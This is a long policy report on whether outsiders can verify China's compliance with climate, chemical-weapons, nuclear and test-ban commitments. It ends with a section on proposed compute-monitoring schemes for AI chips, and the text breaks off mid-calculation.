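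The absence of the United States has had no visible effect on China's reporting so far. China filed its first report three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. It knew by then that he had won and would probably leave the Paris Agreement, but it had prepared most of the report earlier. The review and the questioning went ahead as planned after he announced the withdrawal, and other governments asked about most of the obvious gaps. The second report will be a better test, because China is preparing it knowing that the United States is outside the system.

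The next UNFCCC conference opens in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, so it played no part in the first cycle. Rules already in force set the deadline for the second report, so that deadline does not depend on the conference's outcome.

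## Can outsiders check China's emissions without its consent?

The experts who reviewed China's reports in Bonn had to work from Chinese statistics. Outsiders can also compare those statistics with one another or measure the gases that blow out of China, and neither requires China's consent.

### The missing coal

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes energy figures for the country and for each province, and the provincial figures should add up to the national total. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated emissions from both sets in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*. For 2010 they got 7,693 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the national figures and 9,084 million from those of 30 provinces. The gap of 1,391 million tonnes, or 18 per cent of the national figure, was about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

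Most of the gap came from coal. The provinces together reported using 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, while the national table showed 3,163 million. The statistics bureau blamed the factors used to convert different fuels into a common unit of energy, but these cannot fully explain the gap, because the coal figures also differ in tonnes, which need no conversion.

Guan and colleagues found reasons why the official figures could be too low or too high. Small firms produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009, and many kept no proper records. Some mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved. These gaps would make the figures too low. National targets for saving energy would have the same effect, because they gave officials a reason to prefer low numbers. But provincial officials who exaggerated economic growth to win promotion also had to report enough energy use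 to match it, which would make the figures too high.

In 2015 the bureau raised its coal figures for every year since 2000. It added 600 million tonnes for 2012 alone, more than 70 per cent of what the United States burned in a year, according to *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). The increase is a little smaller when measured by the coal's energy content, at up to 14 per cent, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculate in *Uncertainties around reductions in China’s coal use and CO2 emissions* that the new figures added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11.2 per cent, to China's emissions for 2013, and 7.6 billion tonnes to the total for 2000 to 2013.

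The new figures came from an economic census. As Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) explains, large Chinese companies report their energy use throughout the year, but the bureau only samples smaller ones and estimates the rest. About every five years it tries to count them all and corrects the earlier figures. After each of the first three censuses, it revised coal use almost entirely upwards.

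The 2015 revision nearly closed the gap with the provinces for 2013 by moving the national figure towards the provincial ones. This suggests that the gap came mainly from coal missing from the national accounts rather than exaggeration by provincial leaders. A second gap, of 274 million tonnes in 2012 between the coal China supplied and the coal its users reported burning, also shrank. According to the IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*, the bureau assigned most of this unexplained coal to industry. But it did not publish its calculations, so outsiders cannot rule out that it adjusted some numbers just to make them agree.

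Guan and colleagues had found the inconsistency using only published tables, three years before the bureau corrected it. They could not tell which table was right, and could not have found the problem if China had published only one.

China's energy statistics are more reliable for growth rates than for totals. Korsbakken and colleagues found that revisions to annual growth in energy from coal between 2001 and 2013 averaged only 0.38 percentage points, because the statistics bureau usually raised the figures for neighbouring years together. But revisions of that size can still mislead anyone trying to tell whether emissions have peaked. Early in 2015 the bureau reported that coal use had fallen by 2.9 per cent in 2014, and the International Energy Agency estimated that China's energy-related emissions had fallen by 1.5 per cent. A year and several revisions later, Dialogue Earth put China's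 2014 emissions from fossil fuels 0.5 per cent higher than the year before.

### How much carbon is in Chinese coal?

While the bureau was finding more coal, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015) argued in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* that each tonne contained less carbon than most people assumed. They used measurements from 4,243 mines and a separate set of 602 coal samples, and found that Chinese coal contained a lot of ash, so a tonne gave less heat.

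Liu and colleagues multiplied a tonne's heat content by the carbon per unit of heat, as an inventory does, and then by the share that actually burns:

- International default, as Liu and colleagues used it: 28.2 × 25.8 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 = 0.713 tonnes of carbon
- Their Chinese samples: 20.6 × 26.32 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 = 0.499 tonnes

The figure from the mines was 0.491 tonnes. Liu and colleagues therefore put the figure for Chinese coal about 40 per cent below the default. In fact, 0.499 is only 30 per cent below the default of 0.713, though the default is about 40 per cent above 0.499. They also thought that China had used 10 per cent more energy than its national statistics showed, but the lower carbon content outweighed this. They estimated China's 2013 emissions from fossil fuels and cement at 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 10.4 billion in EDGAR, a widely used international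 database.

Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate*, objected that Liu and colleagues had compared an average for all Chinese coal with 0.713 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal, the default for coking coal. Coking coal is the richest of the five types in the international guidelines, and the Chinese average also included brown coal, which has a default of 0.322. China's official inventory for 2005 had not used the coking coal default. Its figure worked out at 0.533, so the new measurements were only 6 to 8 per cent lower.

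Liu and colleagues had also claimed that China's own 2005 inventory was 12 per cent too high. Teng and Zhu pointed out that the inventory covered lime, steel and other industrial processes that Liu's estimate left out. When only the sources covered by both were compared, the difference fell to between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent. Zhu was not a neutral judge, because she worked at a research institute under the planning commission that had published the inventory, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

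The coal revision then undermined Liu and colleagues' lower estimate. Korsbakken and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' carbon measurements to the new energy statistics. Their results imply about 9.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels alone in 2013, compared with Liu and colleagues' 8.5 billion.

Errors in tonnage and carbon content can therefore offset each other. If a country burns 10 per cent more coal than it reports, but each tonne contains 7 per cent less carbon than it assumes, its reported emissions are only about 2 per cent too low (1.10 × 0.93 = 1.02). Correcting just one of the errors would make the reported total less accurate.

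### Fraud in the carbon market

Figures from individual companies provide another check. From 2013, five Chinese cities and two provinces ran trial carbon markets, in which companies reported their emissions and a separate firm verified them. Records survive for 403 organisations in Beijing, including hospitals and universities, and for 63 industrial firms in Hubei province.

In Beijing, the average gap between the reported and verified figures fell from 17 per cent for 2012 to 4 per cent for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, it fell from 6 per cent to 5 per cent in a year, a change small enough to be chance. The average Beijing report contained 3.7 errors in 2012 and 1.9 in 2015. Many were simple mistakes, such as misreading a meter or forgetting to count a piece of equipment.

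The Beijing government had chosen and paid the verifiers, but for 2015 it made the companies pay. This might have tempted companies to shop around for a lenient verifier. Statistical tests found no sign that they did, or that companies that changed verifier got more favourable results. But these tests treat the verifier's figure as the truth, so they would show no gap if a company and its verifier agreed on the same false number.

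China's national carbon market opened in July 2021. At first it covered only the power sector, which according to S&P Global produced 40 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide. A power plant had to buy allowances if it emitted more per unit of electricity than a set benchmark. Plants that did not test the carbon content of their coal had to use a deliberately high default value, so a test showing a low figure could save a plant a lot of money.

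Some firms faked the tests. One case came to light in the market's first month, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. The environment ministry then sent 31 inspection teams between October and December 2021, and on 14 March 2022 it publicly named four firms that had worked on companies' emissions data, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. China Daily lists falsified test reports, fake samples and invented conclusions among the findings. A correction to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* clarifies that not every firm faced every charge, and S&P Global describes some cases as incompetence rather than fraud.

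The fines were small compared with what a plant could save by under-reporting. Sustainable Investor gives the maximum fine for false reporting as 30,000 yuan, although the authorities could also cut a company's allowances. If a plant emitted 5 million tonnes a year and allowances cost 50 yuan a tonne, roughly the first-year price, understating its emissions by 1 per cent would save it 2.5 million yuan, more than 80 times the maximum fine.

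The government has since tightened the rules. From April 2022, power companies had to file updated data-quality plans on an official online platform and follow them, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022), an explanation of that year's reporting requirements. The ministry also lowered the default carbon value, which reduced the reward for faking a test. National regulations in force since May 2024 set the fine for falsifying data at five to ten times the illegal gain, or 500,000 to 2 million yuan if there was little or no gain. The company in the example would now risk a fine of at least 12.5 million yuan.

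Caixin's *Systemic Issues in China’s Fledgling Carbon Market Put Brakes on Expansion* (2022) reported that fraud had made the authorities hesitate to admit other industries to the carbon market. They extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Dialogue Earth's *Better data key to success of China carbon market* notes that Europe's carbon market also had major fraud cases in its early years. It took government inspectors to expose the Chinese cases.

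### Working backwards from the air

Measuring the air avoids company reports altogether. In an atmospheric inversion, scientists start with the concentration of a gas at a monitoring station, or in a column of air seen by a satellite, and work out where the gas came from:

1. They draw up a first guess of emissions in each area, usually from inventories, and estimate how wrong it might be.
2. They use weather records to trace the air at the station back over the previous days. A computer model then calculates how much a given amount of emissions in each area would raise the concentration at the station.
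3. They subtract the background, which is the concentration in clean air that has not recently passed over the region.
4. They compare the rise they measured with the rise the model predicted, and adjust the emissions to fit. The less certain the first guess is, the more they let the measurements change it.
5. They repeat this for many measurements and often with several models, because an error in the winds can put emissions in the wrong place.

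Take a single region with a first guess of 10,000 tonnes a year, give or take 4,000. The model predicts that every 1,000 tonnes will raise the concentration at the station by 0.5 parts per trillion. The station measures a rise of 8 parts per trillion, which points to 16,000 tonnes. Allowing for errors in the instrument and the winds, that figure is good to within 2,000. Each figure counts in proportion to one over the square of its error, so the measurement gets four times the weight of the first guess:

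(10,000 + 4 × 16,000) ÷ 5 = 14,800 tonnes

If the winds were much less certain and the measurement was good only to within 8,000 tonnes, the weights would be reversed:

(4 × 10,000 + 16,000) ÷ 5 = 11,200 tonnes

With poor data, an inversion's estimate of emissions stays close to the initial guess. If that guess came from the government's inventory, the result may seem to confirm the inventory while hardly testing it.

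### Why is carbon dioxide so difficult?

The method works best for industrial gases with no natural source, because any rise above the background must come from human activity. Methane is harder, since it comes from rice fields and wetlands as well as coal mines. Carbon dioxide is harder still. Plants and soils absorb and release huge amounts of it every day, and the air already contains so much that even a large country's emissions raise the concentration only slightly.

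Many inversions of carbon dioxide therefore don't try to estimate emissions from fossil fuels at all. They take those from inventories and solve for the amount that land absorbs. Suppose measurements show that China adds a net 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon to the air in a year. EDGAR's figure for 2013 was 2.84 billion tonnes of carbon, and Liu and colleagues' was 2.49 billion:

- With EDGAR's figure: 2.84 − 2.3 = 0.54 billion tonnes absorbed by land
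- With Liu and colleagues' figure: 2.49 − 2.3 = 0.19 billion tonnes absorbed by land

A mistake in the coal statistics would thus turn up as forest growth.

Satellites can also detect nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel that lasts only hours in the air and so stays near its source. Guan and colleagues cite satellite evidence that China had under-reported its coal use. Liu and colleagues found that China's energy use grew by 9.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, compared with 8.8 per cent in the national statistics, and noted that satellite readings of nitrogen oxides fitted the faster rate. But a power plant that filters out nitrogen oxides can burn the same coal and emit far less of them, so these readings become a less reliable guide to carbon dioxide emissions as China cleans up its air.

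In 2026 Canada asked China whether it used atmospheric measurements in its inventory. China said in its answer, published by the UNFCCC, that it already used satellite data on fires to estimate emissions from burning straw in fields. It added that its experts had compared the inventory with published inversions during internal checks. They concluded that the inversions were still too uncertain for operational use, because the inversion results fluctuated more from year to year than the inventory did.

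If an inversion has an independent error of 10 per cent each year, the error in the change between two years is about 14 per cent (10 × √2), too large to confirm the 4.3 per cent rise in net emissions that China reported for 2021. The inversion might still detect a lasting bias in the reported figures. Averaging over ten years would reduce the error to about 3 per cent (10 ÷ √10), small enough to reveal a shortfall like the 11 per cent that the coal revision exposed. This works only if the errors are independent, because averaging would not correct a model that gets the forests wrong in the same way every year.

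The larger fluctuations in the inversions may reflect real changes. Plants absorb less carbon in a drought, and measurements of the air show this, while an inventory based on periodic land surveys smooths it out. China did not name the studies it had used or say how far their results differed from its inventory, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the gap. Other countries can run their own inversions without China's consent, but they will have fewer measurements from inside the country if it does not cooperate.

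### The CFC-11 case

Measurements from abroad have revealed a serious violation in China at least once. Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam until governments banned its production under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The ban applied worldwide from 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

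Instead the decline slowed by about half after 2012. In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. They suspected new production somewhere in eastern Asia but could not locate it, because they relied on stations in remote places, which are good for measuring the global average but not for tracing sources.

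Two closer stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded bursts of CFC-11 above the background level when the wind blew from China. In 2019 an international team worked backward from these readings, using models of how air moves, and traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012.

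China at first disputed that it could be the source of so much gas. Meanwhile campaigners and journalists had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The authorities inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material. The same two stations then recorded the result:

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
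|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | about 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | about 5,000 |

Exposure probably helped reduce CFC-11 emissions, but it may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and a related by-product fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first findings appeared in May 2018.

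China could not have prevented the discovery, since the instruments were in South Korea and Japan. China's own records were unlikely to reveal the emissions. Its annual survey of fluorinated gas producers also covers ozone-depleting substances, but operators of illegal factories have a strong incentive not to respond.

But the conditions for detecting CFC-11 emissions were unusually favourable. The gas has no natural source, and new production was illegal everywhere, so the scientists could show that something was wrong without an exact figure. Burning coal is legal, so an outside estimate of China's carbon dioxide emissions would only lead to a dispute over whose figure was more accurate. AI chips emit no distinctive gas, although outsiders can see large data centres from above.

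Detection was also slow and incomplete. About six years passed between the start of the increase and the finding that traced it to eastern China, and the two stations receive too little air from western China to reveal much about emissions there. They also measure emissions rather than production, and much of the illegal CFC-11 probably remains in building foam and will leak out for decades. The stations could narrow the source to a couple of provinces, but only inspectors on the ground could find and close particular factories.

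## Has China accepted stricter inspection in other treaties?

Foreign inspectors have inspected Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s. China has also opened some civilian nuclear facilities to inspection, and it sends readings from monitoring stations on its territory to an international centre that looks for nuclear explosions. The climate reviews, in which no foreign team has visited China, are therefore an incomplete guide to what inspections China will accept.

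### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks that member countries comply. China took part in the negotiations and ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Some ingredients of poison gas are also used to make textiles, pesticides and medicines, so the Chemical Weapons Convention covers ordinary factories as well as arsenals. It sorts chemicals into three lists, ranging from Schedule 1, for chemicals with almost no peaceful use, to Schedule 3, for those that industry makes in bulk. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, along with many plants that make other organic chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these plants to check whether they match their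 declarations.

China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian plants, according to a white paper from its State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That is about 18 civilian inspections a year since 1997, and China says its total is higher than any other country's. In a position paper, China (2023) reported 75 inspections, or 15 a year, for 2018 to 2022, a period that included the pandemic.

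These are China's own counts, but a dispute in July 2022 lends them some support. The OPCW's director-general had said that Chinese travel restrictions would keep his staff from completing that year's industrial inspections. He would be unlikely to have singled out China if few of the planned inspections were there. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, China (2022) replied that it had always received the most inspections. It rejected the director-general's "blame" and asked his staff to respect its Covid-19 policies.

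China later said it had helped during the pandemic by setting up five temporary points of entry, letting inspectors in during public holidays and accepting inspections in two consecutive weeks. Still, the episode showed that a country can accept inspections in principle but delay them at the border.

The other 193 inspections probably include many at sites where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. The convention requires Japan to pay for destroying these weapons, and China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines. China has good reason to want inspectors at those sites, so these visits are little evidence of how much scrutiny it would tolerate of its own conduct.

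### How China tries to limit the inspections

In its 2023 paper, China wanted fewer routine inspections of some kinds and less discretion for inspectors, but it did not ask to end routine inspections altogether. It argued that any changes should not add to industry's burden, and that member governments should approve any temporary measures by OPCW staff.

In one request, China asked the OPCW to reassess the risk of plants handling a certain group of Schedule 2 chemicals and to visit those plants less often. Manufacturers increasingly use these chemicals in place of older flame retardants, and the plants handling them made up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities.

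Another request concerned the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW selects these plants for inspection at random, with some weight given to spreading inspections across countries. It expected the number of countries with plants it had never inspected to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate first inspections in fewer countries. China suggested counting a plant as uninspected again after a certain time. That would make plants in more countries eligible for these inspections, and China would probably benefit because it has the most declared facilities.

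The paper also describes a cross-check that climate reviewers lack. When a listed chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries both declare it, so the OPCW can compare the two figures, which often differ. China attributes this to differences in how countries compile trade statistics rather than to neglect or lying, and it has asked for clearer rules. It has published a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals to help companies work out what to declare.

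### Inspections at undeclared sites

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, which are much more intrusive. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, including an undeclared military one. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access within the site, but it has no right to refuse an inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.

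When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that members should not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Despite this concern, it joined and accepted a legal duty to allow such inspections, which goes well beyond anything in the climate agreements.

Nobody has tested how China would honour that duty, as no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The 508 visits to civilian plants are good evidence that China admits inspectors to sites it has declared, but they don't show what it would do if inspectors arrived at an army base.

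### Nuclear facilities

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. All other members must put their nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors in Japan, for example, check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to make a bomb.

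The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require safeguards in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. China may lawfully make nuclear weapons, so an inspector who found it moving uranium into its weapons programme would not have found a violation. A visit to a weapons plant could also reveal military secrets. For both reasons, China's military sites stay outside the safeguards system.

China volunteered some civilian sites in 1985, before it joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that it was the only one of the five that had not yet submitted any civilian facilities, and that its offer followed the first inspection of such facilities in the Soviet Union. The resulting agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), works as follows:

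1. China draws up a list of peaceful facilities, and can add or remove facilities as it sees fit.
2. The IAEA chooses which facilities on the list to inspect.
3. Inspectors check China's accounts of the nuclear material there and take their own measurements. China must approve each inspector, but if repeated refusals obstruct the work, the matter goes to the IAEA's governing board.
4. If China considers some design information especially sensitive, inspectors read it in China and leave it there.
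5. China may withdraw material from a facility after notifying the IAEA. Safeguards on that material then end.

Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

By April 2026 China had offered 30 facilities for IAEA inspection, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The IAEA inspects far fewer. In 2022 only one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China were under safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, which cites the agency's annual report. In 2024 the five nuclear-weapon states had ten facilities selected for inspection in total, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

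The IAEA chooses which facilities on the list to inspect, so China's consent is not what keeps the number so low. The agency has little reason to spend much on inspecting the five countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons, and the agreement requires it to limit the resources it uses. It does not publish how many inspections it carries out in them, so outsiders cannot compare its work in China with the OPCW's.

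The findings are narrow too. For 2022, the IAEA (2023) reported on declared material in "selected facilities" in the five states. For 2024, it concluded that such material had remained in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow, as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A clean result therefore does not cover the rest of China's nuclear industry.

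In 1998 China signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information than ordinary safeguards do. In March 2002 China became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that, under its arrangements with the agency, China reports its nuclear trade with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These reports help the IAEA check those countries more than they help it check China.

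China has also invited foreign nuclear experts when no treaty required it to. In July 2025, a 24-member IAEA team completed a 12-day review of how China regulates nuclear safety (China Daily, 2025). China evidently accepts some visits by foreign experts, although it avoided one by climate reviewers two months later. But the nuclear team came to advise Chinese regulators, not to check whether China had kept a promise to other countries.

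### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. China was among the first to sign it, in September 1996, but has never ratified it. The treaty can take effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it, and CTBTO (2017), the organisation preparing to enforce it, counted China and the United States among the eight that had not yet done so. China says it supports early entry into force, and in April 2026 it was still reporting "domestic implementation preparations".

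Monitoring has gone ahead without ratification. The treaty provides for 337 facilities around the world to detect shock waves or sample the air for radioactive particles. Eleven are in China, and ten of these were operational in 2013, according to CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*, but they were not yet sending data to the treaty organisation in Vienna. China agreed to start sending data when the organisation's new head visited in August 2013, and the data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). China had signed the treaty more than 17 years earlier.

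The CTBTO certified its first Chinese station, in Lanzhou, in December 2016. Five others were regularly sending data by then, according to the organisation's *First station certified in China* (2016). Four more were certified the following year and another in August 2025. By April 2026 China had built all its stations except one in Beijing, for which it was still choosing a site. China had been the second-largest contributor to the organisation's budget since 2020.

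Chinese staff operate the stations, and data from the two main seismic stations pass through a national centre in Beijing on the way to Vienna. China could interrupt the data, but the organisation would notice, and stations abroad would still record a large explosion. Because of these foreign stations, China's consent matters less than it does for a chemical plant, which inspectors usually have to enter.

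On-site inspection was harder for China to accept. During the negotiations, it opposed letting governments demand inspections based on data from their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. China argued that the few countries with good systems could use them selectively against others. It also wanted any inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, or 34 of its 51 members.

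China gave way on part of this. The final text allows evidence from national technical means if governments obtain it lawfully, and an inspection needs 30 votes, midway between China's figure and a bare majority of 26. When it signed, China declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including the use of spies. China has accepted these terms only on paper, because nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and China is helping to prevent that by not ratifying it.

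### When does China let inspectors in?

The table applies the five questions from the background section to the inspections and monitoring that take place now.

| Question | Chemical plants | Civilian nuclear facilities | Test-ban stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The plants, though inspectors can take samples at some | Chinese operators, with measurements by inspectors | Chinese operators |
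| Who examines the result? | OPCW inspectors | IAEA inspectors approved by China | An international data centre and other governments |
| Where? | Inside the plant | Inside facilities the IAEA picks from China's list | At a distance |
| What may they ask? | Whether the plant matches its declaration and makes nothing banned | Whether nuclear material is where it should be | Whether a signal could be a nuclear explosion |
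| What follows from a bad finding? | Possible loss of treaty rights and referral to the United Nations | Possible report to the UN Security Council | No formal penalty before entry into force |

China has a veto in the Security Council, so the heaviest penalties are less threatening to it than to most countries.

In all three cases the examiners work for an international organisation rather than a rival government, and they mostly deal with sites that China has declared. China also keeps some control over access, for example through its list of nuclear facilities. But these conditions cannot be enough for China to admit inspectors, because the climate review teams were also international and China had them work from Bonn instead of visiting.

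The treaties' rules explain part of the difference. China could opt out of the climate visit, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can opt out of routine inspections. China's climate record therefore partly reflects what other governments were willing to put in the climate agreement.

Equal treatment seems to matter, but China does not insist on it when unequal rules work in its favour. It accepts lighter nuclear safeguards than Japan or Germany because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and looser climate rules because it is a developing country. It faces the same routine rules as everyone else only in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it has received the most inspections.

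China probably had other reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It says it has no chemical weapons, and if so, inspections would reveal few military secrets. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which matters a lot to a country with a huge chemical industry. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty for staying out.

China sometimes supports verification that does not yet exist. It calls for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an "effective verification mechanism", whereas the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. This suggests that China does not always resist foreign inspectors. But supporting a protocol commits China to little while there is no agreed text, and China might be less keen once negotiators had to decide which laboratories to open to inspectors.

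China is much less willing to discuss checks on its nuclear arsenal. In its April 2026 report, it said that asking it to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" because its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It also said that nuclear-weapon states should increase transparency voluntarily and in light of their own security, and it opposed a standard verification system for all disarmament treaties.

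## What would compute monitoring ask of China, and what has Beijing said?

No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, and no government has publicly asked China to accept such a treaty. The detailed proposals for compute monitoring come from researchers. Chinese officials have spoken about AI safety and about American attempts to track chips, but hardly at all about verification.

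### Why monitor chips?

Developers train an advanced AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. A government worried about dangerous models would ideally regulate them by what they can do, but developers often learn that only after training. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, favours using the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, which a developer can estimate before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an emerging standard for closer scrutiny.

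Chips are also easier to trace than software, and the data centers that house them are easy to spot. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of sensitive goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

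Belfield's argument depends on developers continuing to need ever more computing power. He accepts that it would be much weaker if better algorithms let them do the same work with far fewer chips.

The small number of suppliers may not last either, at least for China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, is allowed to sell China its second-tier H200 under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. The more chips China makes for itself, the less a verifier can learn from foreign suppliers without China's help.

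### What could a verifier check?

Two technical reviews cover most of the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews. The measures below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

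The simplest form of compute monitoring is a declaration, in which a government lists its large data centres, who runs them, and how many chips of each type they hold. This needs no new technology, but it gives a rival an estimate of the country's total AI capacity and perhaps the location of military computing. A declaration on its own is also no more reliable than the coal figure in a greenhouse gas inventory.

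Supplier records provide a cross-check. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every change of owner in a registry, with random audits. The records would show how many chips exist and who bought them, which would expose suppliers' customer lists and Chinese manufacturers' output. China may want to keep its output figures from Washington in particular, since American export controls aim to hold back its AI industry. Belfield treats the registry as an early step, and Scher and Thiergart want work on tracking the supply chain to begin soon because it will take time.

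Satellite images can show a large building going up, along with its cooling equipment and power supply, but not how many chips are inside or what they are doing. Governments and companies already take such pictures without China's consent, so an agreement to use them would expose few Chinese secrets. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement, less robust than their main methods. Scher and Thiergart also expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

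The next measure is to ask the chip where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The time a chip takes to respond to a server limits how far away it can be, and several servers together can narrow down the area. Nobody has to enter the building, and Scher and Thiergart note that the method might reveal only a chip's general location. But the owner has to trust that the chip does nothing else for a foreign party. The method also needs new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

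Inspectors could get a firmer answer by visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. They would also see the building's layout and equipment, and might learn who uses the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to grant access, but admit that getting this agreement may be politically difficult. Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state.

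Checks on what the chips compute go furthest, and researchers have suggested several kinds:

- An auditor sends a problem to a chip picked at random. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.
- Sensors measure the electricity that chips use, or devices on the network record the data passing between them. The verifier compares the readings with the work the operator has declared.
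- A computer centre that both sides trust repeats part of a declared job to see whether it gets the same result.
- A secure processor attached to a chip saves copies of its memory and compares them with the declared job.
- Inspectors limit how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give an example with 128 chips.

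Most of these would involve a developer's models, training data and code, which are its most valuable secrets, so researchers are trying to design equipment that examines them and releases only a verdict. The limit on data flow needs no access to code and requires only minor changes to existing technology. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the attached processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they expect most of the methods in their review to need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, though many of these solutions have not been built or tested.

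Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. That would make an early agreement easier, but it is awkward for China because the checks that would best protect its secrets are mostly unfinished, and the ones available now require letting foreigners into its buildings.

### A rule for data centres with more than 10,000 chips

Suppose that China and the United States agree to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips and to let inspectors check the declarations. In China, the rule might work like this:

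1. China declares 20 data centres that together hold 600,000 chips.
2. The inspectors compare this with supplier records, which show that 900,000 chips have been delivered to Chinese buyers.
3. They ask about the other 300,000. Some may be in smaller data centres, which the rule does not cover, and others may be in storage or out of use.
4. They visit some of the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras.

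The comparison in the second step resembles the one between two calculations of fuel use in a greenhouse gas inventory. The fourth step has no equivalent in climate verification, because an inspector can count the chips in a room but can't weigh the coal that China burned last year.

A count shows only how much work the chips could do. Assume that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. A data centre with exactly 10,000 chips would then take most of a year to reach Belfield's threshold:

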